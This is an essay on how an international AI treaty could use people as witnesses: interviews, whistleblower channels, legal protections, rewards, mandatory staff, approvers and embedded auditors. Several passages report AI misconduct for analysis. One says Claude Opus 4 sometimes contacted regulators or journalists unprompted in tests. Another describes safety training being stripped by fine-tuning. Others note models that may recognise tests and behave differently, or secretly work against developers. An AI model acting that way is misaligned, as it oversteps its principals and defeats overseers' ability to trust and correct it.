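Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic and expect interviews to work well for checking a wide range of claims. (Scher also co-wrote the Oxford report, whose many authors did not all have to agree with everything in it.) The two views are closer than they seem, because Harack and colleagues mainly ask whether access to staff could verify an agreement when a state is determined to cheat. Even if interviews can't do that, they can still expose a false roster or a repair that never took place.

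The objection about secrets also depends on whom the inspectors question. A researcher may know how to build the next model, so a government has a strong reason to refuse a private interview. A technician can say whether the servers were running on 9 March without revealing much else. As AI takes over the research, the people left to interview will increasingly be technicians and similar staff. Governments may find it easier to accept interviews with them, though technicians know little about what the chips compute.

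Harack and colleagues would focus mostly on monitoring machines, because counting all the advanced chips is far easier than tracking everyone who might know a secret. Inspectors would still want to talk to technicians, who could report tampering with the cameras and meters.

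## How would whistleblower channels work?

The technician in the last example exposed a false declaration by accident. A whistleblower channel serves people who already suspect a violation and would report it if they safely could. They need a way to contact inspectors without their government noticing, and some protection afterwards.

### Short visits for everyone

Baker and colleagues, who wrote one of the few detailed designs for an AI agreement, assume that a state may try to block or alter its employees' messages as well as punish the senders. Encryption and anonymity networks such as Tor protect a message while it crosses the internet, but they don't help if a camera films the screen or the state has put spyware on the computer. They therefore propose that employees meet inspectors in person, in a building that the inspecting body guards, such as a small office near the workplace.

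If only people with something to report went there, every visit would look suspicious. The state would therefore have to send relevant employees at regular intervals, whether or not they had anything to say. Every visit would last the same length of time, because someone who stayed an hour when colleagues took 20 minutes would be easy to identify. A person with a complicated story might run out of time, so the standard visit should be longer than most people need.

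The hypothetical site would be easy to cover, since two 20-minute visits a year for each of its 120 staff would take 80 hours. Baker and colleagues consider it impractical to send everyone from the largest suppliers to interviews, because TSMC and Amazon Web Services each have around 100,000 employees. The same schedule for 100,000 people would take about 67,000 hours a year, which would require 56 interviewers working six hours a day for 200 days. Finding interviewers may therefore be easier than putting a guarded office near every workplace.

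Baker and colleagues would limit the visits mainly to the most relevant employees. People whom nobody watches closely, such as a freight agent in a third country or a builder who has moved to another job, could use Tor or a similar service instead. After automation, the list of relevant employees should include technicians, cluster administrators and finance staff, whom a list designed around researchers would leave out.

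Visitors also need to know what the state has claimed. A technician who has counted 5,000 chips won't know there is a discrepancy to report unless he learns that the state declared 4,000. He could learn this through the private review of declarations described in the previous section. Alternatively, inspectors can ask for a fact that should match the declaration, without showing the declaration itself. This is simpler for a guard or technician and reveals no secrets to them.

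The state's main fear is that its employees will hand over valuable technology. Both sides would therefore agree in advance on what a protected report may contain. It could describe the violation in general terms and tell inspectors where to look, but it couldn't include digital copies of models, data or code.

These limits would hardly affect an electrician, who can describe a hidden room in a few words. They would be a bigger problem for a supervisor who has read a transcript of an AI agent designing a banned experiment. The transcript may contain code, so the supervisor could only describe it and say where it is stored. The state might then delete the transcript before inspectors arrived.

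Baker and colleagues also suggest paying whistleblowers, but only when inspectors can confirm the allegation independently. Otherwise someone could earn money by inventing a violation. Training, hiring practices and public statements by leaders that reporting is legitimate could also encourage people to come forward. Baker and colleagues doubt that any of this would be enough if a major state chose loyal staff and told each of them very little.

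### Acting on a report without exposing the source

A secret visit to inspectors does little to protect a whistleblower if the inspectors' next step reveals who spoke to them. Suppose only two people know that one account has been using 1,000 chips for months. If inspectors ask for that account's logs the day after one of the two visits their office, the state will have a good idea who talked.

Baker and colleagues list several responses to ambiguous evidence, some of which could help hide a source. Before accusing anyone, the inspecting body could ask for clarification or temporarily check a suspect area more closely, for example by interviewing more staff or examining more of the work done on the chips. If it did this at a dozen sites at once, the state would learn less about which site a report concerned. Inspectors could also wait until many more employees had visited the office.

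Waiting a month could allow several prohibited runs, because under the assumptions used earlier, 4,000 H100 chips can reach the draft treaty's limit in about a week. In an extreme case, the inspecting body could demand that the state switch off some or all of its declared clusters during the investigation. That would stop the suspected run if it was using those clusters, but it would be expensive and would warn the state that someone might have reported it.

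### What the draft treaty promises

The whistleblower article in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is mainly about what happens to people after they report. It covers employees, contractors, suppliers, public officials, researchers and anyone else with relevant information, so an electrician, a freight agent or a loan officer with such information would qualify. It also covers family members and close associates who help a whistleblower or are in danger because of the report.

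Governments would have to prevent retaliation, which the article defines to include blacklisting, visa cancellation and imprisonment. Nondisclosure agreements would not apply to protected reports, so a datacenter worker who had signed one could still speak to an inspector.

Whistleblowers could report to the treaty's technical body, anonymously if they wished, or through a domestic channel connected to it. The domestic channel would be useful if a company were cheating without its government's knowledge. If the government itself were cheating, a report made through that channel would go to the same government.

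Retaliating against a whistleblower or revealing a protected identity would violate the treaty. But the Executive Council would decide whether a violation had occurred, so the accused government could help judge its own case. Under the draft, identities would be disclosed only when strictly necessary, yet the technical body would also have to share everything with the United States and China. The draft doesn't explain how these two rules fit together.

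Member states would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum or other humanitarian protection, along with travel documents and help with secure transit. The draft's commentary cites American precedents. A 1949 law allowed the Central Intelligence Agency to bring up to 100 people a year, plus their immediate families, into the United States. A 1992 law provided up to 750 visas for scientists from the former Soviet Union. The 1951 Refugee Convention protects people with a well-founded fear of persecution, but the commentary warns that states may need to amend or supplement it so that AI whistleblowers qualify.

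Asylum is useful only to people who can leave. The Information reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. A Chinese engineer in that position would need a way out of the country before a foreign visa could help. A sales manager or shipping clerk who already lives abroad could use an asylum offer much more easily.

The commentary suggests that governments could also pay whistleblowers, though it acknowledges that this may look like paying citizens to betray their own countries. It also predicts that some people will come forward because they fear superintelligence. That motive seems more likely among people who understand the project than among warehouse staff who see only crates.

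Nuclear inspections have no comparable protections. According to the commentary, nothing in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty or the inspection rules based on it protects an informant from their own government. Informants have to rely on domestic law, as people in the AI industry do now.

### Who does existing law protect?

Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that this leaves out many AI risks. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter about dangers that no law yet prohibited. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. A treaty would define certain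 activities as violations, but most workers would be protected for reporting them only if their own country's law did the same.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is one of the first laws to protect AI whistleblowers specifically. It covers frontier AI developers' employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or within the company.

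These rules would usually not cover a finance officer at the same developer or a technician who works for the datacenter's operator. California's general whistleblower law might still protect both, since it covers employees who report suspected illegal acts to the authorities. SB 53 may not last in its present form. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that a proposed federal package would move the frontier safety rules of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level.

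European law covers more roles. The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who learn of a breach through their work, including the self-employed and people who work for contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. The breach can be at another organisation they deal with, so a power engineer could report a customer. The EU's AI Act extends these protections to people who report breaches of that act. The EU's AI Office opened an online tool for reporting such breaches anonymously in November 2025.

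An Irish power engineer or a Dutch freight agent would therefore have legal protection if the violation also broke EU law. But the directive leaves national security and classified information to individual governments, so it would give much less protection to someone who exposed a secret state project.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025 and tried to speed it through in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups have urged the committee responsible for the bill to support it. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, supporters will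 have to reintroduce it.

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors of almost any business that pays them for work, so an electrician or freight agent could qualify. The Legal 500 describes it more narrowly, as protecting workers at AI companies. Covered workers could report a breach of federal law related to AI, a security weakness that might let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond to a serious danger.

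Two details of the bill would matter for a treaty. First, it protects reports made outside the company only if they go to regulators, law enforcement agencies or Congress. It doesn't mention international inspectors, so an American who reported to them might have no protection. Second, it defines "employer" as whoever pays the worker. If an AI developer pressed a security company to remove a guard who had talked, the guard would have a claim against the security company but perhaps not against the developer.

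A worker who won a retaliation case would get the job back, twice the lost pay and compensation for other losses, including legal costs. But retaliation is often hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company says the dismissal had nothing to do with her concerns, and Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody could prove otherwise. Keeping a whistleblower's identity secret from the start may protect them better than a lawsuit years later.

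The table shows whom each measure would cover if the violation fell within its scope.

| Law or proposal | AI developer's own staff | Datacenter contractor | Power worker or freight agent | Finance officer | Protects reports to a treaty inspector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Only those who handle safety risks | No | No | Only with safety duties at a developer | No |
| EU directive and AI Act | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not specifically |
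| U.S. Senate bill | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not specifically |
| Draft treaty | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Another American proposal, the Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act, was listed for the House floor on 30 November 2026, according to Newsroom America. Better protection for contractors would be relevant if the government ran an AI project itself, since private firms would probably build and maintain much of it.

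The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, as senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced it in 2025, would give people who report violations of chip export controls 10% to 30% of the resulting fines. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a later bipartisan push in Congress for stricter chip controls in the year-end defence bill. Freight agents and finance officers would be well placed to earn such rewards because they see false customers and mislabelled goods. But the scheme covers illegal exports from the United States, so it would not reward people for reporting a hidden cluster inside the country.

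### Reporting on one's own government

A whistleblower who exposes a company can often turn to the government for help, but exposing a secret government project may be a serious crime. Under China's criminal law, illegally providing state secrets or intelligence to a foreign organisation normally carries five to ten years in prison, and the most serious cases can bring a life sentence or death. A 2023 revision extended the counter-espionage law beyond state secrets and intelligence to other documents and data that concern national security.

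These laws apply to datacenter contractors and bank clerks as well as researchers. China rewards workers who report safety hazards to its own authorities, but it also pays people who report suspected spies. An engineer who contacts a foreign inspector would therefore have to worry that a colleague might report the contact for a reward.

The United States can also imprison people for disclosing its secrets. Employees of a classified project can take concerns to an inspector general or to Congress through approved channels, but giving classified information to a foreign inspector could lead to prosecution under the Espionage Act. The Senate bill wouldn't help them because it protects only lawful disclosures. Both governments would need to change their laws so that reporting to the inspecting body was no longer a crime.

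The Russian chemist Vil Mirzayanov is an example of what can happen without such a change. He worked at the institute that developed a new class of nerve agents, now known as Novichok. His job included making sure chemical traces outside the buildings did not expose the work to foreign intelligence. In September 1992, as governments were finishing the Chemical Weapons Convention, he and another scientist, Lev Fedorov, revealed the programme in a Moscow newspaper.

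Russian authorities arrested Mirzayanov the next month and charged him with disclosing state secrets. His closed trial began in 1994, and prosecutors dropped the case after public and international pressure grew. His warning was accurate, but other governments did little with it. The convention's members did not add Novichok agents to its lists of controlled chemicals until 2019, the year after a Novichok attack in Salisbury, England. Protection from prosecution would have spared him the trial, but it would not have made governments act on his evidence.

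### What have rewards achieved?

Some of the best evidence on paying whistleblowers comes from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. When someone's original information leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the SEC pays them 10% to 30% of the money it collects. By September 2023 it had awarded almost $2 billion to nearly 400 people, according to the SEC's *Whistleblower Actions During Government Shutdown*.

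About $600 million of that came in the 2023 financial year. Since an award can't exceed 30% of the penalties, Baker and colleagues infer that whistleblowers contributed to at least $2 billion in fines. The annual total fell to about $255 million in 2024, according to Outten & Golden's *A Year of Change, A Year in Review* (2026), and to just over $60 million in 2025. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists 48 recipients, who received about $1.25 million on average.

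The SEC rejected all 24 claims it decided in the last three months of 2025, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. By August 2026 it had awarded more than $88 million to 25 people in the same financial year, Whistleblower Network News reports. Totals vary so much partly because a few awards are very large. One award of $279 million made up almost half of the 2023 total. This variation makes the reward hard to count on for someone deciding whether to risk a career.

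These figures show that insiders' information often helps investigators, but they don't show how many of those insiders would have come forward without the money. A 2024 study by the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, found that rewards lead to more whistleblowing, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments*.

More reports also mean more work. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in the 2025 financial year, and two people sent about 12,000 of them. It denied awards to 275 people, more than five times as many as it paid. A state could try to overwhelm an AI inspecting body by using AI systems to write thousands of plausible false reports. Reports made during in-person visits would be much harder to fake in bulk.

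Some of the SEC's whistleblower rules would need changing for a treaty. The SEC doesn't pay people who provide information only after officials have asked about the subject. Under the visit system, inspectors would ask everyone questions, so that rule could disqualify almost every whistleblower. The SEC's approach to accomplices is more suitable. In 2025 it reduced four awards because the whistleblowers had taken part in the wrongdoing or profited from it, but it still paid them. After automation, many of the people who know most about a violation will be accomplices, and they will need a similar reason to talk.

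Funding the rewards is a bigger problem. The SEC pays whistleblowers from a fund that it fills with penalties from violators, and bases each award on what it collects. In one 2025 case, a whistleblower had helped investigators substantially but received nothing at that point because the SEC had not collected any money. A state that breaks an AI treaty is unlikely to pay a fine, so treaty members would have to fill a reward fund in advance and set award amounts without reference to penalties.

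China was one of the five largest foreign sources of tips to the SEC in 2025. Some people there are evidently willing to contact a foreign regulator, though the SEC doesn't say how many. Their tips concerned possible breaches of American securities law, and reporting those is much less risky than exposing a secret project of the Chinese government. Someone who exposed such a project could not safely spend a reward while living in China, so money would be of little use to them without a way to leave.

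In 1953, during the Korean War, United States aircraft dropped leaflets that promised $100,000 and asylum to the first pilot who delivered a Soviet-built MiG-15 fighter. A North Korean pilot, No Kum-sok, landed one near Seoul that September. He received the money but said he had never heard of the offer and had defected because he wanted to live in the United States. Routine visits would at least make sure that AI workers knew what inspectors were offering.

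### Could AI systems report violations?

Baker and colleagues suggest that developers train automated engineers to report violations. This is appealing because, if AI agents do the research, they may be the best-informed witnesses, especially to banned research on declared chips, which most staff would never notice.

Some AI models have already reported apparent wrongdoing in tests. Anthropic said in May 2025 that its Claude Opus 4 model sometimes contacted regulators or journalists about apparent fraud when it had email access and instructions to act boldly. Anthropic warned that a model with incomplete or misleading information could accuse innocent people.

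False alarms could add up quickly. Anthropic's most-used internal platform has roughly 30,000 agents. If one in 10,000 sent a mistaken report each day, a hypothetical rate, that platform alone would produce about three a day. Inspectors would need some way to check AI reports before acting on them.

An agent might also miss a real violation. A state could divide a banned experiment into harmless-looking tasks, or tell the agents that inspectors had approved it. Even an agent that recognised the violation would need a way to report it. On an isolated cluster, its messages would go only where the state allowed, so inspectors would have to install a tamper-proof device to forward reports. The state would worry that the device could leak its secrets. One compromise would be to limit each report to a job number and a code for the type of violation.

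The most serious objection is that whoever controls an AI system can remove the reporting behaviour. Training of this kind can be fragile. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues undid much of the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. A state with a capable model from before the agreement might not have to remove anything.

Baker and colleagues reply that whoever removes the behaviour could also talk. This is true, but it may add very few witnesses. One person could order the change, another could make it, and the state could then copy the altered model to every site. If a third person tested it, and each of the three had the 0.5% yearly chance of talking assumed earlier, the chance of exposure would be about 1.5% a year. An AI system could also do the retraining, leaving only the person who ordered it as a possible witness.

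Inspectors could make removal riskier by staging a fake violation at a declared site and checking whether the agents reported it. They would also have to confirm that the model they tested was the one the state normally used, for example by comparing cryptographic hashes of the two. Even then, a model might recognise the test and behave differently the rest of the time.

None of this would work at a hidden cluster, where inspectors can't test the models or install a reporting device. A report from there would have to come from a person, such as a guard who discovers that the site isn't on the list.

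## Could a treaty require that people stay in these roles?

A state can drop most of the people an inspector would question once AI can do their work. A treaty could require declared sites to keep people in certain jobs. Inspectors would then know in advance whom to question, and an unfilled job would itself be a violation. It is much easier to establish that a job is unfilled than what a cluster was computing.

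A treaty could require a named person's signature for every large training run, a second approver from outside the developer, a minimum crew for each cluster, or auditors who work inside the developer. Recent experience at AI companies is relevant mainly to the auditors.

### A signature for every large run

Under the first rule, no training run above a set size could start until a named person had signed a statement of its purpose, size and dates. Inspectors would compare the signed statements with the cluster's job logs. A large job without a signed statement would be a violation whatever it computed. Inspectors could also interview anyone who had signed.

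The number of approvers needed depends mostly on the threshold. The table covers training runs of the sizes that the draft treaty would monitor but not ban. For each size, it shows the maximum number of runs that a site with 100,000 H100 chips could complete in a day under the earlier assumptions, and how many full-time approvers the site would need if each signature took an hour of reading.

| Size of run | Most runs a day | Approvers needed |
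|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | About 350 | About 43 |
| 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | About 35 | 4 or 5 |
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 3 or 4 | 1, part-time |

A real site would also serve customers and run smaller experiments, so it would need fewer signatures. With a low threshold, a developer would still be tempted to employ one person who signs without reading. Raising the threshold would encourage developers to split runs, as described earlier, so each project's total monthly compute should require a signature too.

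An approver could also sign for a ten-day run and never learn that AI agents had changed its purpose on the second day. A short closing statement after each run would give the approver a reason to check whether the run had followed the plan.

### A second approver from outside

Nuclear weapons offer a precedent for shared approval. Until 1963 Britain hosted 60 American Thor missiles under a dual-key arrangement. A British officer held the key that launched the missile, and an American officer held the key that armed its warhead.

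For AI, an official of the inspecting body could hold the second key. The official would learn about each large run before it started, and the inspected state would have little power over someone it had neither chosen nor employed. Reporting a problem would be part of the official's job, so it would take much less courage than whistleblowing.

The main drawback is that the official would see secret plans for unreleased models. An official from a rival state could also refuse runs just to slow the other side down. A treaty could limit this by giving the official one day to object on agreed grounds. The run could then start, and any objection would go to the inspecting body. Officials from third countries would cause less suspicion, but few people have the expertise. David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab, estimated in 2025 that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with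 a very large amount of computing power to develop a frontier model. Reviewing a plan takes less skill than carrying it out, but good candidates would still be scarce.

The Thor arrangement relied on a physical lock. A second signature on a form cannot block a job in the same way, because the inspected state controls the software that starts jobs. Enforcing the rule would require chips that block any large job without both digital signatures, and the security features for this still need development. Until they are ready, inspectors could only check afterwards that both people had signed.

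### A minimum crew for each cluster

A staffing rule would make the most difference for cluster administrators, who are among the easiest datacenter workers for AI to replace. The rule might require two of them to be on duty at all times, with full access to the job logs.

Staffing two posts around the clock takes about ten people. If each cost $300,000 a year, they would cost $3 million a year together, or 0.15% of the $2 billion chip order described earlier.

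The crew would add only a small chance of a leak. In the earlier example of banned research on declared chips, perhaps three people had to know. If all ten administrators also noticed the research, and each had the same invented 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, the yearly chance of exposure would rise from about 1.5% to about 6%. Inspectors would gain more from questioning all ten about what ran on their shifts.

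American nuclear plants already work under a rule like this. A plant with one operating reactor normally needs at least four licensed operators on each shift, and has up to two hours to replace someone who unexpectedly can't work. But in 2021 the regulator accepted a plan for three operators to run up to 12 small reactors designed by NuScale. The crews were required for safety, so a more automated design was a good argument for smaller crews. An AI treaty would have to state that the administrators are there as witnesses, or developers could argue every year that better software had made them unnecessary.

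Administrators with nothing to do would make poor witnesses. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that automation can make a system harder to oversee, partly because people lose skills they no longer use. A treaty could give administrators real work, such as choosing five jobs at random on each shift, examining them and recording what they found. A state could still pick loyal administrators, but to hide a violation they would have to keep writing false entries that matched each other.

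### Auditors inside the developer

The draft treaty lists embedded auditors among the methods its technical body could use. They would work at selected high-risk organisations, such as former AI research groups and projects that are hard to distinguish from banned research. An auditor who is there every day may notice things that no inspector would think to ask about.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, urge governments to consider placing independent third parties inside certain AI companies to audit or supervise their research, even without a treaty. The 22 authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The proposal is modeled on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations resident inspectors at power plants, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises banks.

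They also suggest that companies file standardised reports on how much of their research AI does, where they use AI in high-stakes research decisions, and how they oversee it. These reports would help an inspector see when people were losing their part in decisions, but wouldn't oblige a company to keep anyone in a job. Chan, Winter and colleagues warn that a government could abuse badly designed powers, for example by slowing research at every company except one it favours.

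### What became of the September pledges

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring outside evaluators into the company. They would have desks, access badges and the right to publish key findings without Anthropic's editorial control, according to *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026). Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

Six days later, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that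 embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that a METR team had also started work with "employee-like access" by 15 October. METR's November report on the speed of Anthropic's research came from a separate project that began before the pledge, as Sam McCandlish explained in the post that ETV Bharat reproduced.

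On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | Subject | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which employees they may speak to |
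| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities, but only within that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; no publication of results on internal-only models |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. thezvi argues that OpenAI has fallen short of Altman's pledge, and that none of the four projects checks whether the company follows its own safety rules. OpenAI does allow some safeguards. Transluce can publish which of its requests OpenAI refused, and its unredacted findings will go to the board's Safety and Security Committee.

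Under its terms, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This restriction would be especially damaging in a treaty, because a government with the same right to withhold confirmation could suppress any interview that contradicted its declaration.

Evaluators may also hold back criticism because they want to be invited again. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face, but needed six days over three visits, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight*. OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the researchers pointed out gaps. They stood by their findings, but said the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders had influenced how they drafted and redacted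 the report.

Employees may also be afraid to help. OpenAI dismissed three people that autumn for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues feared searches of their personal phones.

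Treaty auditors would need a legal right to enter, choose their own questions and speak to any employee. Their technical task might be easier than an evaluator's, though, because they would mostly have to find out whether a run took place as declared. Evaluators' tests often can't predict how a model will behave in the real world, researchers told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

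### Letting everyone see the research

A few auditors can examine only a small part of what thousands of AI agents do. *AI 2040*, from the AI Futures Project, proposes a much more open alternative. Its Plan A is an arms control deal in which the United States and China regulate frontier AI together. Under what it calls total research transparency, the public could see almost all of the code, experiments and training runs at the leading projects. The models themselves would stay locked away, even from the researchers.

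Outsiders could then look for violations without waiting for an insider to talk. A METR employee who supports the idea describes the present system's restrictions in the blog Planned Obsolescence. For one risk report, METR had to link every question to a specific danger in advance, and couldn't simply ask a company to describe its training process. Company lawyers and communications staff then reviewed the answers. A friend of the employee compared this process to checking a building's security by asking whether the owner knew of any unlocked doors.

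Under this plan, companies would lose extremely valuable secrets, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. Planned Obsolescence therefore expects governments to settle for a more limited plan based on outside auditing.

The openness would also help hidden projects. The AI Futures Project guesses, very roughly, that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under total transparency. Its guess falls to 47% if researchers and auditors worked inside a guarded site and released only redacted reports, and to 14% if nobody could leave or send information out. It accepts the leaks because it worries more about bad regulation than about secret projects. That choice is harder to defend for the inspections described here, because a secret project that could copy methods from public records would need fewer researchers, leaving fewer people who could expose it.

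### Would people understand what they approve?

Requiring a person to approve the work does little good if it is too complicated, or there is too much of it, for them to follow. Bodkin and colleagues call approval without understanding meaningless. They quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who says he barely looks at raw code any more. They also cite randomised experiments in which programmers who used AI to learn a new software library understood it less well than those who did not.

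They propose testing the people as well as the work. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research and ask those responsible to explain it in a meeting of about 90 minutes, without help from AI. If nobody could explain an important part, the developer would have to pause that work, and any release that depended on it, until someone could.

Auditors wouldn't have to check everything. If people failed to understand a quarter of the work, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they failed to understand only 5%, it would take 90 audits to have the same chance.

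Treaty inspectors could use the same method on approvers by asking them to explain a random sample of the runs they had signed for. The standard could be fairly low, since an inspector mainly needs to know why a run took place, what data it used and whether anything unusual happened. The pauses would slow research to a speed that people can follow, which some parties to a treaty might welcome. However, this method might not reveal secret runs, because approvers who can explain every declared run may not know about them.

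### Would it pay to cheat on staffing?

People slow AI research down, and each delay holds back more progress as AI gets faster. Chan, Winter and colleagues calculate that, if AI took over all AI research and no other bottleneck appeared, a year of progress at today's pace might eventually take about five weeks. Waiting one day for a signature would then mean losing about ten days of progress at today's pace. States would therefore be most tempted to remove people when research was moving fastest, which is also when inspectors would most need them.

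But that calculation assumes research without limits. Under a treaty that capped training and banned the most dangerous research, a state would gain much less by skipping a signature. Waiting a day for one would add about 3% to the 29-day run in the earlier example, and the chips could do other work in the meantime.

Missing staff are also easy to detect. An inspector who arrives unannounced at 3 a.m. can count the administrators on duty without seeing any code. A state trying to evade the requirement would do better to fill the posts with people who do what they are told, and inspectors would need interviews and comprehension tests to detect this.

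### What about sites that nobody declared?

None of these rules would put a witness inside a hidden cluster, because a government that conceals a datacenter won't admit an auditor or ask a foreign official to approve its runs.

The rules could still affect which kind of violation a state chooses. Compulsory administrators, outside approvers and auditors would make banned research on declared chips riskier, so a state might turn to a hidden cluster instead. A large hidden cluster would give inspectors many more potential witnesses, but one with 1,000 chips might add only a few dozen.

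The draft treaty would also let its technical body track where people who used to do restricted research live and work. If inspectors did the same for approvers and cluster administrators, they might notice several experienced people leaving declared sites at once. Such monitoring is intrusive, and it would reveal little about a project that AI could run with newly trained staff.

### When leaders explain the evidence away

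Inspectors can do everything right and still have no effect if the people who receive their findings don't want to act. The AI Futures Project lists this among the ways its plan could fail. In some of its scenarios, monitoring works, but regulators defer to companies or officials convince themselves that a risk is acceptable.

Something similar happened at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio that had resident inspectors. In 2001 staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission suspected cracks in the nozzles on top of the reactor and drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of the year. The owner objected, and the agency let the plant run until mid-February 2002. In March workers discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The agency's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare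 the owner the cost of an early shutdown. The agency's chairman rejected that conclusion.

A treaty could reduce this danger by setting some consequences in advance. For example, if a large job had no signature, the cluster might have to stop, without any vote, until the state explained it. This would work best for simple facts, such as an administrator being absent or guards turning away an auditor. Someone would still have to judge whether an experiment counts as banned research.

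Auditors could also send their findings to every party at the same time, so that no single government could suppress them. The governments might still agree to overlook a small violation if they feared that confronting it would end the treaty.
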